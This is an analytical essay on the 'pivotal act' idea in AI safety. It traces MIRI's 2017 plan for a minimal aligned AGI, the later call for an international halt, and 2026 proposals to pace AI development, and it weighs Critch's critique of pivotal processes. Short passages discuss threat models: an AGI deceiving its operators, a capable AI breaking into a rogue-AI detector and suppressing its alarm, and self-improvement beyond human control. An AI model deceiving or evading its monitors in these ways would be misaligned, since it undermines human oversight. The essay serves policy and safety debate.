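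They also discussed what happens if people rush and get the alignment only 95% right. Bensinger thought this would be more dangerous with CEV than with a limited AGI, because an AI that has learned most of human values, with a few errors, might create suffering on an enormous scale. Kosoy agreed that even a tiny risk of this is terrifying, but thought it unlikely. The alignment researcher John Wentworth pointed out that an AI that is 5% off about everything gets within 5% of the best outcome, whereas one that is wildly wrong in 5% of situations could be disastrous.

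MIRI didn't say how long the stable period should last. Bensinger compared it to the "long reflection" proposed by the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, in which humanity would settle its deepest moral questions before committing itself. He thought their timescales were far too long, at least in calendar years, because copies of human brains running quickly on computers could finish the reflection in a few years. At the speed of Yudkowsky's fifty researchers, three calendar years would give the copies thirty thousand years of thought.

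### From the end of the danger back to present research

The remaining steps are about how to end the danger. MIRI expected that people would need a risk-mitigating technology (step 4). It believed several future technologies might work but didn't name them. One reader guessed that it meant things like intelligence enhancement and whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a brain on a computer).

In 2017, MIRI gave no reason for thinking that only a technology could end the acute risk period. Yudkowsky's reason is that if people could end the danger without a superintelligence, they could do it now, and he sees no such act. That argument is weaker than it seems, because people may be able to do things they are not yet willing to do, such as banning AGI development worldwide. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) confirmed that politics had been the obstacle, so Step 4 was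 partly a forecast about governments. The difficulties of reaching and enforcing an international agreement were so obvious that, until recently, MIRI had placed much more hope in using an aligned AI to keep AGI from spreading.

The technology also has to arrive in time. MIRI expected AGI to come before any other technology that could end the danger, so the most likely source was a task-directed AGI that does science and engineering for its operators (step 5). MIRI thought that if anyone could use early AGIs safely at all, they could automate a fairly small set of tasks that would be enough to end the danger. The builder might be anything from a small startup to a large international collaboration.

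Step 6 is building what MIRI called minimal aligned AGI, which has only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period. MIRI expected alignment to be very difficult and thought each extra capability would make it considerably harder.

Some readers were confused about how a minimal AGI relates to a Task AGI. One asked whether MIRI now expected people to build a minimal AGI first, then a Task AGI, and finally an AGI they could trust with the whole future. The simplest interpretation is that steps 5 and 6 describe the same machine. "Task" refers to the kind of goals it has, and "minimal" to how much it can do.

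MIRI thought that a success of this kind would have two causes. The first (step 7a) is that a well-run project, which MIRI called "operationally adequate," has a technological lead long enough to spend a substantial amount of time on safety. Such a project has enough resources, keeps its research secret, has strong security, and gives alignment work very high priority.

Two of the criteria concern who is in charge. MIRI used "trustworthy command" to mean that the whole chain of command understands how dangerous the work is, and that managers without technical expertise won't interfere if the technical leaders need to abort the project or delete its code. It used "a commitment to the common good" to mean caring about both the welfare of people alive today and the very long-term future, with enough humility not to rush ahead with every idea that sounds good.

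In 2017 MIRI didn't believe that any project met all these conditions, which creates a problem for its advice. A MIRI employee later recommended that the groups pushing AI forward aim for the pivotal act that is easiest to align. A critic objected that a pivotal act takes a great deal of good judgment, and that people racing to build more capable AI had shown they lacked it.

The second cause (step 7b) is that the project understands its own system. Developers should be able to explain how the system breaks down a problem, what each part is working on, and what they are assuming when they conclude that it is safe. MIRI compared this with secure software, whose designers can give a simple account of why it has no unforeseen weaknesses. The developers should also reject any change to the system that would make such an account impossible.

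Step 8 is to steer the field toward kinds of AGI that are easy to understand and align, before anyone builds AGI. MIRI expected that most kinds would take years of extra work to align after they were built. Yudkowsky estimated that the first groups to build AGI would have between three months and two years before too many others had it, so several years of extra work would probably take too long. MIRI did its own research on this step by studying gaps in people's understanding of reasoning and decision-making.

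This step matters a great deal to the chain because every later step depends on developers understanding what they build. But MIRI now says that nobody understands the inner workings of present systems well enough to control them completely, and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares describes AIs as "grown, not crafted." By MIRI's standards, then, the field has achieved neither the easily understood designs nor the understanding they were supposed to make possible.

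### How the act determines the machine

MIRI's outline implies that developers should first choose what an AI will be used for, then build only what that use requires. Developers usually make a system as capable as they can and then look for uses.

Arbital's *Minimality principle* says that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan for preventing the next AGIs from destroying the world, perhaps six months later. A slightly more powerful AI is slightly more dangerous, so a plan's danger depends on the thinking that the AGI has to do. The least dangerous plan may therefore include actions that look very risky.

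Persuading every government to ban AI development sounds much milder than building a machine for scanning human brains, but it may require more dangerous abilities from an AGI. To persuade well, the AGI must predict how particular people will react and find whatever will change their minds, and it could use the same abilities to deceive its operators. An AGI could perhaps design the scanner by thinking almost entirely about molecules, as in Yudkowsky's example of the fifty researchers.

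A drastic plan can also require a lot of dangerous thinking. Yudkowsky's stock example, burning all GPUs, would rely on self-replicating microscopic machines that melt the chips. He says it isn't the easiest act to align, because the machines would have to work in the complicated open world. In 2022 he had in mind an act he considered easier, but he didn't name it because he thought it too was far outside what people would accept, so nobody else can check whether it would be easier or would work.

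The principle also applies inside the AGI. One example on Arbital is an AI searching every possible domain for strategies to achieve a goal. This may sometimes be necessary, but it is dangerous, so a well-designed AI would do it rarely and otherwise search within a single domain. When it needed to search more widely, the programmers would be able to see this, and the operators would have to give permission and check the results before it continued.

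In Bensinger's more specific version, the AGI would do large amounts of ordinary engineering and only rarely think at the level of the very best human minds. It would think only about one small cube of space and want to build a particular machine there. It would be unlikely to plan against its operators or make itself smarter, because it would never think about them or itself.

Wentworth objected that ignoring the rest of the world is different from leaving it unharmed. An AI that built tiny machines in a cube one meter wide, and ignored everything outside it, might still give off as much waste heat as a nuclear bomb. Bensinger proposed putting the cube in Antarctica or on the Moon and monitoring it closely. He argued that people can guard against waste because, unlike a hostile AI, it doesn't try to get past them.

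This answers the objection about heat but leaves a larger gap, which Bensinger acknowledged. He didn't know what research would let developers control what an AI thinks about, as opposed to what it does. The principle describes a property that the first AGI should have, but not how to produce it.

Under the principle, developers should choose the act that requires the least dangerous thinking among those that would end the acute risk period, rather than simply build the safest AI they can. Without the restriction to acts that would end the period, the best choice would be a machine that does nothing. A perfectly safe AI, like the theorem prover, can be useless for this purpose because it may be unable to perform any such act.

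Nobody will know for certain which acts belong in *A*. Suppose an AGI has an 80% chance of carrying out one act without a disaster, and the act has a 50% chance of ending the danger. A second act has a 60% chance of avoiding disaster and a 90% chance of ending the danger. If these chances are independent, the first act succeeds 40% of the time and the second 54%. The second is better even though it requires more dangerous thinking from the AGI, so developers would have to weigh the risk of causing a disaster against the risk of failing to end the danger.

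At least two people misread "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI," taking it to mean that developers should do as little alignment work as possible and then use the system immediately. Others understood that the system should have few capabilities, but thought this was a substitute for making it reliable. Bensinger answered both misreadings in *Two clarifications*, writing that developers should make alignment their top priority and also minimize the system's capabilities. A good plan should work, or at least fail safely, even if the system turns out to be much smarter than developers intended.

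A commenter then asked about a third approach, in which developers would do their best on safety, accept that some problem would appear in more powerful versions, and keep the system well below that level of capability. The reply was that a project would probably be in a very bad position if it had to rely heavily on this with its first AGI. The more promising design is an AI that doesn't look for solutions its makers don't want. An AI that looks for them and fails only because it lacks hardware would become dangerous with more hardware.

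### What became of the plan

MIRI asked its donors in 2017 to fund about ten more research staff, mostly software engineers, and it moved to new alignment projects that relied heavily on engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that this research had "largely failed," because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Bensinger later explained that the research had produced results, but too slowly. They thought AGI would probably arrive before the work was finished.

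MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan and publishing its views. In its 2024 strategy update, it announced that its first objective was now for the major governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. The halt would last until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of malicious or careless hands. Public communication came second, in support of that objective, and alignment research continued at a lower priority.

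Two things had changed MIRI's mind. It had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. When Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, attended a US Senate forum on AI, the majority leader opened it by asking attendees to estimate the chance of a doomsday scenario. MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but it changed course because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work.

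Lisa Thiergart, who worked on the update, dissented, arguing that MIRI was better at research than at influencing the public, at least in the medium to long term, and should do technical work that regulators could use. A commenter thought MIRI was too pessimistic about alignment, since perhaps ten or twenty people had ever tried original approaches to it. The commenter pointed out that physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. A field can seem hopeless until somebody drops a shared mistaken assumption. It's fair to say that the failures prove little, but that is no reason to expect a breakthrough within a particular number of years, which MIRI's earlier plan required.

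MIRI has since repeated its call for a halt in stronger terms. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, it said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) reported that it had a communications team and a governance team, which had drafted an international agreement and planned to work on ways to verify how people use AI chips. It expected to spend about $3.2 million on outreach in 2026 and $2.3 million on research, mostly on governance. It still supported a small amount of alignment research.

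In 2026 MIRI wrote that human survival depends on a moratorium that countries coordinate and enforce worldwide for as long as necessary. In an interview published that October, Soares put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 50%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026). He wants governments to stop training of general-purpose AI and researchers to work on specialized systems, such as those for cancer research.

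A halt gives people more time, but someone still has to solve alignment. In the 2024 update, MIRI reported that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer thought humanity should attempt this at its current level of ability. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for example by uploading human minds to computers, and then leave the problem to the resulting smarter people.

The table compares the two plans.

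| | The 2017 outline | The plan since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What stops others from building unsafe AGI | A technology that a limited AGI helps to develop | An international halt |
| Who acts | One well-run AGI project with a lead | The governments of the major powers |
| What must exist beforehand | AGI designs that their makers understand | Political will, and ways to check compliance |
| Who solves full alignment | People working in a stable period, with AGI available | Enhanced humans, in Soares and Yudkowsky's view |

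The reasoning behind the two plans is largely the same. In 2017 MIRI wanted to remove the time pressure before anyone made irreversible decisions, and it still does. The 2024 update describes the goal as ending the acute risk period, and it raises the possibility of a large international project to do so. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Bensinger used the old argument to support the new policy. He wrote that a long pause is necessary because, once smarter-than-human AI exists, people will have very little time to make it safe before it spreads and causes human extinction.

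The halt also explains why human enhancement could become central to the new plan. In 2017 MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the danger, so enhancement was too slow to be the main approach. If governments stop AGI development, enhancement has time to arrive first. The new plan therefore depends on the halt lasting until enhancement arrives, and MIRI doesn't know how long that will take.

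It is also unclear who would decide when the halt should end. MIRI has said at different times that it should last until somebody has solved the alignment problem and, in *The Problem*, at least until scientists agree that people can build superintelligence without destroying themselves. Scientists might agree on a solution that doesn't work, so the second condition could be met without the first. MIRI acknowledged in 2024 that regulators may find it hard to tell when it is safe to proceed. It said one advantage of enhancing human intelligence is that it is much easier to tell whether people have become smarter than whether a superintelligence is safe. But enhancement only postpones the difficulty. MIRI would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built a superintelligence, so the enhanced people would eventually have to decide whether theirs was safe, and everyone else would have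 to decide whether to believe them.

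## The looser meaning: stopping or delaying everyone else

MIRI wants a halt that lasts until somebody can build a superintelligence safely. Many people would call such a halt a pivotal act from the day it took effect, because they use the term for anything that stops everyone else from building unsafe AGI, or delays them for a long time. Under Yudkowsky's definition, whether the halt counts also depends on how likely people are to use the time well.

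### The case for the looser meaning

People could check whether an act was pivotal in the looser sense. Inspectors could count the world's large computers, find out who runs them, and see whether anyone is training a powerful system. They might miss a hidden project, and they would have to judge which systems are unsafe, but this is still far easier than measuring how much an act changed the probability that the next billion years go well.

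The looser meaning also lets people discuss the danger from other developers without first settling how long alignment will take. They can judge whether an act would stop the other projects even if they disagree about what should happen afterwards. MIRI's own outline dealt with the danger from other developers first.

Yudkowsky's writing encourages this reading too. In *AGI Ruin* he describes a pivotal act as one that "prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world." His usual example, burning all GPUs, would take away hardware other developers need without making any AI safer. He also tests proposals for aligning AI by asking whether they could align a system able to shut down every GPU in the world. Someone who learned the term from that essay could reasonably conclude that an act is pivotal because it stops other developers.

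The essay is also unclear about how long the protection has to last. In different places, Yudkowsky writes about stopping somebody from destroying the world six months, a year, two years or three years later. These seem to be guesses about when the next developer would catch up, but a reader could easily take them as the length of protection he thinks is enough.

Yudkowsky had been clearer in November 2021. One participant in a discussion with him thought that destroying every chip factory on Earth might be a borderline pivotal act. Another disagreed, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories or found algorithms good enough to build AGI on the old chips. Yudkowsky was willing to count an act that eliminated the large collections of GPUs and kept anyone from assembling new ones. That would suspend AGI development until somebody chose to lift the restriction, whereas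 losing the factories would only cause a costly delay.

Arbital also lists this kind of act, preventing all hostile superintelligences, as a potential pivotal act. Yudkowsky adds that "in the nice case" the prevention is only temporary. A permanent block would work like the joker in his deck of cards, so he wants a block that people can remove but that doesn't wear off by itself.

Common usage is often much looser. *What are "pivotal acts"?*, an explainer from the AISafety.info project, says the term typically means an act that significantly delays AI progress or limits who can build dangerous AI. According to the explainer, even a human attack on a single AI laboratory might count in typical use. Yudkowsky rejects that version in *AGI Ruin*, pointing out that stopping one company's research group would still leave an open-source project free to destroy the world a year later. The looser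 meaning is easiest to defend when the act stops or delays every other developer.

The reader who gave up partway through Arbital's article said they would keep using "pivotal act" the way they heard others use it. Most words get their meanings this way, and a definition that few people read has little effect on how people use the term.

### Delay and a plan for using it

Raemon complained in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* that people were stretching the term to cover "things that delay AGI for a few years or decades." A delay alone may leave everyone facing the same odds later.

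One commenter replied that a delay can qualify if somebody has a way to turn the time into a good long-term outcome. For example, six years of protection is enough if a second plan is sure to succeed as long as humanity survives for six years after the first AGI. Without such a plan, the protection has to last as long as people turn out to need, for example until they have fully solved alignment for an AGI that acts on its own. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's examples were all open-ended and preferred them for that reason, since predictions that people will do something very new within a set number of years are often wrong.

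Another participant agreed that the second part was necessary and said that the people who called mere delays pivotal had no such plan. The point had seemed new to them when this participant raised it in person.

A third commenter's usual example of a pivotal act was delaying AGI by ten years and using that time to solve alignment. This commenter expected alignment to become much easier once people know what AGI looks like, but still too hard to solve in the lead of about six months that OpenAI was thought to have over the rest of the world. Ten years would be too short if, as Bensinger expected, full alignment takes decades of experience with working AGIs.

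A simple model shows how much depends on this disagreement. Suppose researchers have a constant chance of solving alignment each year, and let *m* be the number of years after which they are as likely as not to have succeeded. The chance that they succeed within a delay of *D* years is then

1 − 2^(−*D*/*m*).

If *m* is ten years, a lead of six months gives them about a 3% chance, six years gives 34%, ten years gives 50% and thirty years gives 87.5%. If *m* is fifty years, a ten-year delay gives only 13%. The figures are invented, and real research doesn't progress at a constant rate, especially if seeing the first AGI would make the problem much easier. Even so, the same ten-year delay could be pivotal if alignment is fairly hard and merely helpful if it is very hard. With an open-ended delay, nobody has to guess *m*, as long as people can find a solution.

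The model also shows why a plan added to a delay must include a reason to think the delay is long enough, since anyone can attach "and then solve alignment" to any delay. A careful user of the term would therefore have to say who will do the research, what they will be able to study, and roughly how long they will need.

### When the rivals are gone and time is still short

People may still be in a hurry even after outside competition has permanently ended. *Shutting down all competing AI projects*, a LessWrong post, argues this with a story about a group of people who enhance their own intelligence in stages, trying each new version of the method on only a quarter of the group in case it has side effects. Eventually they build a limited AI that copies their minds into a computer and permanently removes the threat from every other project. The post also assumes that the AI keeps them all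 sane, and that any superintelligence they build will have exactly the goals they choose for it. A majority can vote to launch the superintelligence or to take away a member's vote.

The group intends to take its time. Then the members with the newest enhancement notice that it has changed their values. They will lose their votes if the others find out, so they have a reason to push for launching the superintelligence immediately, with goals from a popular proposal that nobody has examined closely. They are also the most capable members of the group, and probably the most persuasive.

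The author worries that the popular proposal has a serious flaw, as a published version of Yudkowsky's CEV proposal did. That version gave extra influence to people who want to hurt others. Although it was fairly well known, the problem went unnoticed for years.

The author also describes a version with ordinary people in charge, in which the limited AI will allow a launch if two thirds of voters agree. One side has enough votes, but its share falls every year, so it may decide to launch while it still can. This seems more plausible than the first story because it requires only a group that expects to lose power, with no enhanced minds or secret change of values.

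The author admits that every detail makes a particular story less likely. The stories are meant only to refute anyone who is sure that no such path exists. They do that, but they don't show how often an act that stopped every rival would leave people with too little time.

The post was originally titled "A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time," and readers first argued about what the term means. John Wentworth objected that an act must buy ample time to be pivotal. Martin Randall answered with Arbital's example of the fifty fast-running researchers, which counts as pivotal even though the researchers might not succeed. The definition requires a drastic increase in the probability of a win, and ample time is only one way to get it. Wentworth marked his agreement.

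The author defended the title as normal usage. Critch's first essay treats a pivotal act as the forcible shutdown of all other AGI projects, and commenters who disputed much else in it seem not to have objected to that usage. The author also knew of no other established term for an AI that removes the pressure from competing projects.

But the author changed the title anyway, because the old one implied that stopping the rivals was good. Stopping them makes extinction less likely, but it may also give somebody the security to build a superintelligence that works exactly as designed and has terrible goals, which could be worse than extinction. Stopping them might therefore not be good on balance, and Yudkowsky's definition covers only good acts.

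The author then gave a clearer example of an act that is pivotal in the strict sense but gives people little extra time. In it, the United Nations Security Council authorizes an AI that saves humanity from almost certain extinction. For political reasons, people must then quickly choose goals for a superintelligence. All the options are good except one, which would lead humanity to die out gradually and contentedly over a few dozen generations. The AI has greatly improved humanity's chances, but people still have very little time to find the flaw.

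### Whether the act has to use AI

The sources disagree about whether a pivotal act must use powerful AI. *What are "pivotal acts"?* includes the use of powerful AI in the typical meaning and reports that Yudkowsky intended it too. But it also gives the example of an attack on a laboratory, which needs no AI, and says this would count in typical use but not under Yudkowsky's definition.

Arbital's definition doesn't require a pivotal act to use AI. Yudkowsky's list there has separate entries for powerful human intelligence enhancement and for what a limited Task AGI could do.

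In *AGI Ruin*, the act requires an AGI only because Yudkowsky sees no other way to end the danger. If he is wrong, and governments stop AGI development with inspectors and treaties, it would be odd to say that the danger had ended without a pivotal act merely because nobody used an AI.

Wentworth seems to have used the term in this wider way. *Shutting down all competing AI projects* notes that, in an earlier discussion, he apparently treated successful AI regulation as a pivotal act and doubted only that it was feasible. MIRI later adopted the term "pivotal use," which makes AI part of the meaning. That would exclude a treaty however well it worked, so the cases below allow any means.

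### Five cases under both meanings

| Case | Looser meaning | Strict meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A ten-year worldwide delay with no plan | Yes, if ten years counts as long | No, unless the time happens to improve the odds a great deal |
| The same delay with a plan to solve alignment | Yes | Yes, if the plan has a good chance of finishing in ten years |
| Fifty researchers running at 10,000 times normal speed | Not literally, since nobody else has to stop | Yes, on Arbital's account |
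| Strong human intelligence enhancement | No | Potentially, on Arbital's account |
| A verified international ban | Yes, while it holds | Only if it lasts long enough, or leads to something that does |

The uploaded researchers are an awkward case for the looser meaning. Every other project continues at its usual speed, but a competitor who is six months away is five thousand subjective years away for the researchers. The post on internal time pressure calls this pivotal because it removes the pressure. It isn't pivotal if the test is whether others can still build unsafe AGI, since they can, and the researchers have to act on their results before that happens.

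Strong enhancement doesn't stop anyone either, and some of the enhanced people might join AI companies and bring unsafe AGI closer. Its place on Arbital's list depends on the hope that much greater intelligence would help people work on alignment, or persuade others to wait, more than it would help them build dangerous systems.

An international ban, by contrast, satisfies the looser meaning immediately but improves the long-run odds only through what happens while it lasts. A ban that lapses after ten years falls in the first or second row of the table, depending on whether anyone has used the time. The nearest example on Arbital, a world government that monitors dangerous technologies, is only a borderline case.

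### Measures from 2025 and 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little more than two weeks before releasing it to a limited group of users, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The pause may have made Astra safer, but it falls far short of a pivotal act even in the looser sense, because it left every other developer free to continue. To qualify, a pause would have to include every developer able to build a dangerous system, last for years, and be hard to break.

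A month later Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed that the whole industry slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that "an extra year or two" before AI models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He added that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

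He doesn't use the term "pivotal act," but his argument has the form that Raemon's commenters asked for. He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying these risks in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can now learn a great deal from current models. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists ways he would use the time, including more reliable operations, alignment work, more testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

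If Amodei is right about what two years would achieve, his proposal might come close to meeting the strict definition, since greatly reducing risk is much the same as drastically increasing the chance of a win. Whether he is right depends on how hard alignment is. In the model above, two years gives a 50% chance of success if *m* is two, but only 13% if *m* is ten.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks two years is much too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research. He also thinks the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown that long probably requires an international deal.

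Amodei's own conditions make this a serious problem for him. He wants any slowdown to leave the United States and its allies ahead of China, so without a deal it can't last longer than their lead. His plan has three steps: giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as company employees, agreement among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and finally global coordination. Anthropic has committed to the evaluator access on its own, but evaluators can only check that developers are slowing down, and only a global agreement would cover everyone.

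Governments' first responses were discouraging. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto reported that President Trump had said no to a slowdown and that China's leader had dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook." His piece is commentary on the news, and either government could still change its position. The two countries have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline doesn't slow AI development, but it could help with a later agreement.

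In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and proposed legislation instead. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also pace the most advanced AI and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people in control. Laws like these could slow every developer in one country, which a voluntary pause can't do, but every other country with capable developers would need similar laws.

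Anthropic also adopted a short delay of its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future AIs more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), finds this hopelessly inadequate. Even on what he considers an optimistic assumption, that Anthropic's models will take six more generations to reach the dangerous level after self-improvement takes off, the waiting periods would total 84 days.

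Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's policy to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers per hour to 50, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. Amodei presents the 14 days as a first step and an experiment, so treating them as his whole policy is unfair. But a limit that binds one company for two weeks at a time seems able to be pivotal, in either sense, only if others are persuaded to adopt something much stronger.

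*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* also objects to the plan itself, apart from the length of the delay. It argues that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful operations and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Amodei hopes that a leading company can get its competitors to adopt better safety practices, but the commentary replies that Anthropic's race to stay in front also drives them toward superintelligence. If so, the delay has to offset the acceleration that the same strategy causes.

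The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, contains even less that could count as a pivotal act in the looser sense. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and none of these measures delays anyone. Amodei notes that it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and such evaluators could one day help verify a slowdown. To qualify, the accord would need legal force, a limit on what companies may build, and a way to include developers in other countries.

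Proposals for a verified halt come much closer to the looser meaning because they are meant to cover everyone from the start. The 2025 draft agreement on preventing the premature creation of superintelligence would qualify if the major powers adopted it and it worked. That would require governments willing to sign, inspectors able to find hidden projects, and penalties strong enough that no country expects to gain by cheating.

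To meet the strict definition, a halt would also have to last until people could build a superintelligence safely, or give them a good chance of learning how before it ended. MIRI proposes using the time for human enhancement. A halt that needed renewing every few years might be enough if governments kept renewing it, but nobody could be confident at the signing that they would.

Lifland suggests a way to reach such an agreement. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States is serious. He then wants the United States to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, while also trying to slow China down. The delay would then again depend on the size of the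 American lead, unless the efforts to slow China succeeded.

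## The critics: many actors, or many small steps

The kind of treaty Lifland wants would require many governments, none of which could end the danger alone. Andrew Critch thinks humanity should look for this sort of change. He accepts that the world needs a large change of course, but he doesn't want one person, institution or AI to make it. Paul Christiano and others instead doubt that any particular step has to be large. Someone could accept either objection and reject the other.

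### Act, outcome and process

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch distinguishes the changed situation, which he calls a pivotal outcome, from the way people bring it about. The outcome results from a pivotal act if a single agent (a person, an institution or an AI system) produces it, and from a pivotal process if several institutions each do part of the work.

Critch's example is an "AI immune system." The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a worldwide network of devices emits non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. If one institution built all this and imposed it on everyone, it would be performing a pivotal act. If companies designed the emitters and a number of states each chose to install them on their own territory, the same network would result from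 a pivotal process. Critch admits that the example needs many improvements before it could make humanity safe. He asks readers to suppose that it would work, because his subject is how such a system would come about.

Critch thinks the process is safer because institutions can make the change in pieces. He also thinks it is easier than a pivotal act. A laboratory that planned to burn everyone else's GPUs would frighten its competitors, who would worry that it might destroy the world by mistake and would hurry to carry out their own pivotal act first. It would also have to hire people willing to break property laws and ignore national borders. Critch imagines a chief executive wondering whether one of these employees will slip out with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the company for what the employee considers the greater good.

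Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no AI weak enough to be safe by default could stop every other AGI. Yudkowsky concludes that somebody must use a powerful AGI despite the danger, while Critch concludes that nobody should try to do the whole job alone. The premise supports both conclusions about equally well, and the choice between them depends on whether many actors can organize themselves in time. Critch claims that trying to do so is safer and more practical than a single act, but not that it will succeed.

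### Who monitors and who enforces

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the example was too vague to judge. He asked whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AIs had rewritten the world's software so that nobody could break into it, even through hardware flaws. He also asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He wanted to know whether drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan, and who would control the drones. He said he had written "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, since a plan can sound milder simply because its author has left out the frightening parts.

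Other commenters tried to fill in the details. One, who knew a good deal about hardware security, pointed out that engineers can already build systems that are practically impossible to hack. These run fixed programs from read-only memory, accept very little input, and use several computers that vote on each result. Another doubted that a detector of rogue AI could work like this, because it would have to process large amounts of information from unsafe computers and receive ongoing software updates. A very capable AI could probably break into it, and would only need to suppress the alarm until it had moved some computers out of the emitters' range.

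The hardware expert also believed that emitters producing non-nuclear pulses still require a conventional warhead, in which case the network would be firing missiles at computers. A false alarm would then mean striking an innocent target, and even a correct alarm about a computer in Russia or China could mean firing a missile into a nuclear-armed country that had never agreed to the plan.

These objections are about an example that Critch deliberately left unfinished. They do show that sharing the work among many institutions doesn't remove the need for monitoring and force. But Critch was comparing two routes to the same outcome, and Yudkowsky's questions are mostly about the outcome. People might well be less afraid of inspections that their own legislature has approved, and can repeal, than of the same inspections by a foreign company. That doesn't settle whether enforcement on this scale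 needs a dominant power, whoever sets it up.

Bensinger objected more directly to the comparison. He distinguished a choice that is less likely to *cause* a disaster from one that is less likely to be *followed* by a disaster. When the US Food and Drug Administration blocked Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, it prevented any harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, an AGI project that renounces pivotal acts may become less dangerous itself while doing nothing about the next project. Critch has to show that his process is safer in both ways, but his reasons mostly concern the first.

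Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but didn't want people to treat pivotal acts as shameful. He argued that even if there is only a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act, it will be unprepared in those cases if nobody feels able to discuss such acts. A critic in the same discussion put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at 2–5%. Bensinger gave pivotal processes about the same chance of being how humanity survives, if it does. He proposed that each side publicly describe the other's option as worth evaluating, while also stating its low estimate.

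This argument is a better defense of research and debate than of a laboratory's plans. An outside researcher can study how someone might shut down the world's AGI projects without frightening the people who run them, but a company that says it intends to do so will frighten them. Critch's strongest complaint is about such companies, so people could accept Bensinger's argument and still want AI companies to renounce pivotal acts.

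### Whether the concept requires a single actor

Yudkowsky's definition on Arbital doesn't limit the number of people involved, so a treaty among a hundred states would be pivotal if it drastically raised the probability of a good long-run future. But Critch uses the term for something a single agent does, which the word "act" also suggests.

The examples on Arbital mostly feature a single project because Yudkowsky expects rivals to catch up quickly and governments to do nothing useful. He therefore thinks only a group that already has AGI could act soon enough. This is a prediction about who will be able to help, and the strict meaning of "pivotal act" does not require a single actor.

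MIRI's own change of plan illustrates the difference. The halt it has sought since 2024 would need the governments of all the major powers, so in Critch's terms it would be a pivotal process. To support it, MIRI had to change its view of what people could achieve, but not its definition.

Critch values a process partly because people can carry it out piece by piece, but parts of a halt achieve little on their own. Better software security protects everyone who installs it, even if others don't, whereas a ban that covers forty countries does nothing to stop a project in another country. Involving many actors in a measure like the ban makes it less frightening, but no easier to complete in stages.

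### The objection to turning points

Critch wants a pivot with many people behind it. The critic who compared AI to a nuclear power plant, in the discussion under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, doubts that a pivot is necessary.

Engineers make a nuclear plant safe by intervening at many points in the chain of causes, adding layers of defense, and preventing one failure from setting off another. The critic granted that a dramatic rescue can work. If armed police had stormed the control room at Chernobyl and shut the reactor down properly, they would have prevented the disaster. But the critic argued that most of the safety comes from other kinds of intervention, and that the same is true of AI.

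The critic also thought that the search for a pivotal act replaces a messy problem with a tidier but harder one. Stopping every AGI project at once may be more difficult than improving the existing mix of companies, laws and incentives, even though a clear story about tiny robots destroying GPUs is easier to think about.

The critic found it highly implausible that no smooth path leads from the present to a good future, but plausible that humanity won't take such a path without significant deliberate effort. The critic suggested deciding which direction the world should move in, then looking for forces that could push it that way, such as profit, professional culture or the usefulness of a technique. For example, developers may come to want parts of alignment because aligned systems perform better or because alignment theory helps them design competitive products. The critic didn't claim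 that this would be enough, but thought such forces could become strong enough without any event that people at the time would recognize as decisive.

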